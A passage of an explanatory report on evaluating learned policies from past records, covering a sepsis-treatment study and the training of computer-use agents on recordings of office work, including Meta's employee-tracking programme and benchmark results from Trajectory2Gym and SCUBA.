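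In the diuretic study, Lee and colleagues trained their policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on those from 2019. They also checked that their estimate of mortality under the clinicians' policy matched the actual rate. That check can reveal a poor description of how clinicians behave, but it cannot rule out hidden confounding, because the clinic example passes it too. A sensitivity analysis can show how strong the confounding would have to be to change the conclusion.

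Another useful check is to evaluate policies known to be bad. If giving no treatment to patients with sepsis scores higher than the doctors' decisions, the evaluation should not be used to approve any other policy. The clinic's doctors would notice the problem as soon as they saw a policy of weak treatment for every severe case ranked above their own decisions. An evaluation that passes this test may still be wrong about a policy with less obvious faults.

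### Putting a learned policy in front of physicians

A prospective test can contradict an evaluation based on past records. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first evaluated a sepsis treatment policy on the records of 6,928 patients. For each new patient, the policy finds similar past patients, estimates mortality under 12 treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest estimate. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that the policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors, with an interval of 1.22 to 4.61.

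The advantage disappeared in some difficult cases. Among patients with abnormal measurements in several organ systems, the policy's estimate was 2.98 points below the doctors', though the interval for the difference included zero. The researchers then ran a randomised experiment in which 228 critical-care physicians chose treatments for up to six complex written cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

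| Who or what chose the treatment | Share of choices rated optimal |
|---|---:|
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| The policy's single recommendation, always followed | 31.8% |
| Physicians shown a single recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians shown options to avoid | 42.9% |

The policy that looked better than physicians in the records did worse than unaided physicians on these cases. The researchers had chosen hard cases, so the result does not apply to sepsis patients in general. The experiment also used descriptions of patients and judged recommendations by expert opinion instead of survival. If the experts shared a mistaken belief with other physicians, a correct but unusual recommendation would count as wrong.

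Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it, though their advantage over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. When the advice was poor, they often chose a neighbouring dose, which was much more likely to be optimal than one further away. Some said the advice made them think harder. An off-policy estimate assumes that physicians carry out every recommendation exactly, so it can't predict how patients would do when physicians adjust the advice.

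## Agents trained on recordings of office and computer work

A recording of office work can contain every click and keystroke, as well as screenshots. Developers want such recordings to train agents that operate ordinary software. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities developers wanted, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Nobody had many useful records of people at work, so companies would have to produce them.

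### What the screen does not show

In an invented example, an accounts clerk handles 1,000 invoices. She clicks "Pay" for 950 and "Hold" for the other 50, because the warehouse phoned to say those goods never arrived. Nothing on the screen distinguishes the two groups, so an agent that copies her most likely action pays all 1,000 invoices, including the 50 she held.

The clerk also compares the bank account number on each invoice with the one on file. When they match, she clicks "Pay", and the recording shows the check only as a short pause. If fraudsters change the number on 1 invoice in 10,000, a recording of 1,000 invoices probably contains no case where the check changed what she did. An agent that never looks at the number would then reproduce the recording as well as one that checks it.

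Tasks that people decline may leave no trace in the log. If a manager asks a clerk in person to pay a supplier without paperwork and the clerk refuses, she never opens the payment form. The log then contains many examples of paying and none of refusing.

These errors are predictions based on how cloning works, not results from tests of office agents. They should matter much less for simple operations such as choosing from a dropdown menu, because the recording shows both the menu and the click. Recordings should therefore be better for teaching an agent to operate software than for teaching it what to decide when using it.

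### Meta's recordings of its own staff

In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing a tool called the Model Capability Initiative on their computers. The tool recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in a list of work apps and websites, and took occasional snapshots of the screen, according to a Reuters report in Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). Meta wanted its models to get better at using computers as people do, which is the part of office work that recordings capture best. The models still struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, for example.

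Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters in May that the tool covered more than 200 apps and websites and captured the contents of emails and direct messages sent to US staff. One employee analysed its log files and concluded that it also recorded code changes, web addresses and copied text. She argued that an agent could learn from this data which menu option to choose and what to do next. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about them.

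If she was right, the recordings could also have taught agents to make business decisions, where unrecorded reasons matter more. Emails and messages would supply some of the reasons for a decision, but phone calls and corridor conversations would still be missing. The tool also did not read files or attachments, according to a CNBC report cited in TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*.

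The recordings were part of a wider plan. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted agents to do most of the work and learn from the moments when employees had to step in. Their corrections would be especially useful because, as in DAgger, they cover situations the agent itself got into.

In early June, after weeks of employee protests, Meta scaled the programme back. It let people pause recording for 30 minutes at a time, widened the exemptions and began to summarise activity instead of recording the exact words typed, as heise online's *After protests* describes. These changes protect privacy but also affect what an agent could learn. Employees would probably pause the tool during sensitive tasks, so the log would contain fewer of them. A summary such as "edited a contract" would not show what the employee changed.

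On 22 June, Meta paused the programme entirely. Stan (2026) reports in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* that all of Meta's staff had been able to access sensitive data, including private conversations. Bosworth later said that a researcher had put some of the data in the wrong place and that there had been no outside intrusion.

He also gave a technical reason for letting more people opt out. In an interview described in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he said the tool was collecting too much of the same kind of data, and that variety matters far more than volume. The protests probably influenced the decision too.

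The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the recordings, so the programme provides no evidence about how well such training works. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned. That could create another gap, because the employees who volunteer may do different work from those who don't.

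### Variety and repetition

Bosworth's view about variety has some experimental support. In *Trajectory2Gym*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use software tools in tasks such as changing a customer's order. The training examples came from a "teacher" model working in simulated software, not from recordings of people. They tested the models on two benchmarks that simulate customer service, Tau1 and Tau2, and on a third, BFCL, that tests whether a model uses software functions correctly.

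Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, separately on two sets of 14,819 runs. They picked one set at random and chose the other for variety, which gave it 942 more kinds of step sequence. The average score was 68.2% with the random set and 70.6% with the more varied one.

In another test, they increased the number of examples they aimed to include for each kind of sequence:

| Target examples per kind | Runs in training set | Average score |
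|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 13,986 | 72.3% |
| 3 | 14,819 | 70.6% |
| 4 | 15,805 | 69.4% |

The score fell as the training set grew. But each figure comes from a single training run, and one task in the smallest test can move the average by 0.56 points, so these differences are only suggestive.

The weight each run gets in training can matter more. Developers often cut a long run into several training examples. If all examples count equally, a run cut into three has three times the influence of one left whole. When Hu and colleagues gave every run the same total weight, the average score rose from 59.9% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from Tau2, where the score rose from 52.5% to 74.2%. In workplace recordings, a few employees' afternoon-long spreadsheet sessions could similarly outweigh hundreds of short tasks.

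Developers also filter out runs that ended badly, but the runs that remain can contain few difficult moments. Of the 34,772 runs that passed Hu and colleagues' checks, 40.9% had at most two decisions to learn from, and only 10.0% included an approved decision after a real error. The researchers had the teacher model carry out new tasks designed to produce the rarer sequences. This raised the average score from 69.1% to 72.6%, though the BFCL score fell from 80.4% to 77.6%. Part of the gain may come from having more data, because the researchers did not hold the amount constant.

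### Writing in the missing reasons

Many computer-use agents write some reasoning before each action, but a recording of clicks contains none. Developers can have a language model write the reasoning afterwards, then train the agent on both the reasoning and the actions. OpenCUA, an open-source project from 2025, does this with recordings of people using desktop software. The added reasoning can connect a click to the purpose of the task, which may help the agent when the same button appears elsewhere on a new screen.

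The model that writes the reasons is given the screen and the click, but not the phone call from the warehouse. Suppose 20 of the clerk's 50 held invoices are for more than $10,000, as are 190 of the 950 she paid. When asked why she held one of the 20, the model may write that the amount was unusually high. An agent that learns this rule holds all 210 large invoices, including 190 it should pay, and still pays the 30 smaller invoices for missing deliveries. It also gives a plausible explanation each time, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

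Developers can test a reason like this by applying it to the rest of the log. Following the rule would have led to 210 holds, but the clerk made only 50, so it can't be her whole reason. Even after ruling out wrong explanations this way, developers would still lack any information that only the clerk had.

It is safer to write in a goal than a reason, because a goal is easier to check. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, did this with software tutorials. The videos showed the screen but came with no list of clicks, so the researchers had to reconstruct the actions too:

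1. The agent searches for videos relevant to its task and discards those that don't show the software in use.
2. A vision-language model compares successive frames and infers what the presenter clicked or typed.
3. A language model removes irrelevant actions, such as aimless cursor movements.
4. The vision-language model considers every stretch of two or more consecutive actions and writes a goal that the stretch would achieve. A video with 20 actions has 190 such stretches.
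5. A further check removes stretches whose actions do not achieve the stated goal.
6. While the agent works, it receives at most one stretch at a time as an example.

The agent's success rate was higher with videos than without them, by 2.1 points on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, and by 4.2 points on WebArena, a set of web tasks. These gains reflect the whole procedure, not just the written goals. The check in step 5 is feasible because the frames show whether the presenter searched for all matching cells, though they don't show why the presenter wanted to find them.

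### Keeping mistakes in view without teaching them

People at work mistype or open the wrong menu, then go back. If developers cut only the mistakes from a recording, the corrections that follow make no sense.

Hu and colleagues therefore keep a mistake as context without training the agent to reproduce it, which is also how Slinko and colleagues treat a wrong step in a coding run. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent looks up an account by email address and gets the message "user not found". It then asks for the customer's name and ZIP code and finds the account that way. The failed lookup and the error message stay in the history, but the agent is trained to imitate only the later steps.

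The method gives each decision *t* a value *m*ₜ of 1 if the agent should learn to imitate it and 0 if not. In simplified notation,

*m*ₜ = *R* × *Q* × *e*ₜ × *v*ₜ,

where each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

- *R*: the run completed the task.
- *Q*: the run included the required steps in the right order.
- *e*ₜ: the software accepted the action.
- *v*ₜ: the tool was available to the agent, and any identifier it used, such as an order number, had already appeared in its input.

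The last condition would be useful for office recordings. A clerk may type a supplier's number from memory or from a note on the desk. An agent trained to copy that step learns to enter numbers it has never seen, so it may invent one for a new supplier.

Hu and colleagues compared these rules with a looser selection of steps from successful runs. The stricter rules raised the average score from 65.2% to 68.0%, again with one training run for each. The comparison changed several rules at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from not imitating failed steps.

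The rules check whether the identifiers used in a step were on the screen, but not whether the reason for the step was. If the clerk holds invoice 4417 because of a phone call, the step passes because the invoice number was on the screen. Software also accepts many wrong actions, such as paying the wrong supplier. In a benchmark, a program can catch such errors by checking the final result, but recordings of ordinary office work seldom come with such a check. The formula also excludes every step of a failed run, including the good steps, which Slinko and colleagues' method keeps.

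The complete method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 40.1% to 68.0%, but it made some models worse at simple requests. In one BFCL category, where the right response is a single immediate function call, scores fell by 6 to 13 points for four of the five model sizes tested. Hu and colleagues suspect the models learned to gather information first, even when they already had what they needed.

### Human demonstrations in Salesforce

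In *SCUBA*, Dai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested whether recordings of people help agents use Salesforce, a program for managing sales and customer service. They wrote 300 tasks based on interviews with users. One task, setting up a sales territory with several rules, takes 31 steps across eight pages. Annotators recorded themselves doing the tasks, and agents then attempted the tasks with and without a recording of the same task or a similar one. The agents received the recordings as input, and the models were not trained on them.

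Some agents worked through a browser and received the text of each page as well as a marked-up image. The others controlled a whole desktop, mostly from screenshots alone:

| Agent | Success without demonstration | Success with demonstration | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 (browser) | 51.3% | 53.9% | 22.9 | 21.3 |
| o3 (browser) | 45.7% | 50.0% | 26.7 | 25.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (browser) | 34.7% | 46.2% | 24.1 | 23.9 |
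| Gemini 2.5 Pro (browser) | 31.0% | 46.2% | 15.6 | 19.5 |
| Agent-S2.5 with GPT-5 (desktop) | 39.0% | 40.4% | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (desktop) | 27.0% | 47.7% | 35.2 | 32.1 |
| OpenAI-CUA (desktop) | 16.0% | 28.9% | 31.3 | 27.3 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (desktop) | 2.7% | 9.2% | 35.4 | 37.7 |
| OpenCUA-7B (desktop) | 0.7% | 5.4% | 31.2 | 33.6 |

Every agent had a higher success rate with demonstrations, but the two success columns may not cover the same tasks. Most of the percentages with demonstrations correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 260 tasks, not 300. GPT-5 solved 154 of the 300 tasks without demonstrations. If 40 tasks were left out, its success rate without demonstrations on the other 260 was between 44% and 59%, depending on how many of the 40 it had solved. Demonstrations helped if the rate was 44% and made it worse if the rate was 59%. The small gains for o3 and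 Agent-S2.5 are uncertain for the same reason.

The larger gains remain despite this problem. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 81 tasks on the desktop without help, at most 31% of 260, well below the 47.7% it reached with demonstrations. The five other agents also improved even under the least favourable assumption.

With demonstrations, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose by 15 points, but it took about 25% more steps per task and its average cost rose from $0.24 to $0.31. Dai and colleagues attribute the lower efficiency to shortcuts that Gemini could use but the human demonstrators had not. Gemini may also have taken more steps because it now finished long tasks on which it had previously stopped early.

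Dai and colleagues found that demonstrations mainly helped agents plan their steps, but agents still failed because they clicked in the wrong place. OpenCUA-7B did badly even though its developers had trained it on recordings of people using many other programs. Dai and colleagues say the model could not use the demonstrations effectively. But UI-TARS, another small model, also did badly, so the cause may be model size rather than the recordings.

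These demonstrations were also easier to learn from than ordinary office recordings would be, because annotators made them for that purpose and each task's instructions stated what to do. The test therefore could not reveal errors an agent makes when a person's reasons for choosing one action over another are not recorded.

### Practising in simulated software

An agent can also learn by trial and error in a copy of the software, where a program scores each attempt. It then sees the results of actions that no employee took, including its own mistakes.

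Hu and colleagues' tests include some models trained this way, but the comparison is of little use for judging recordings of people. On Tau2, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 74.2% after learning purely by imitation, while two models of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, MUA-RL-8B and MidTool-RL-8B, scored 25.8% and 29.2%. The models also differed in training data and in how much text they could take in, and the imitated runs came from a teacher model in simulated software. The result shows that imitation can work very well when developers can construct the examples and check each step, which they can't do with an archive of office recordings. A fairer test would train one copy of a model on human recordings and another through practice on the same tasks.

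Simulated software takes work to build and maintain. Dai and colleagues would have had to create a new Salesforce test account to get back to the exact starting state, so they reversed only the settings that each task was expected to change. If an agent changes something else, that change may remain for the next attempt. They also wrote a separate check of the result for every task.

A simulation can leave out the same things as a recording. If the copy of the accounts program doesn't include the warehouse, and the scoring counts every paid invoice as a success, the agent learns by trial and error to pay all 1,000 invoices.
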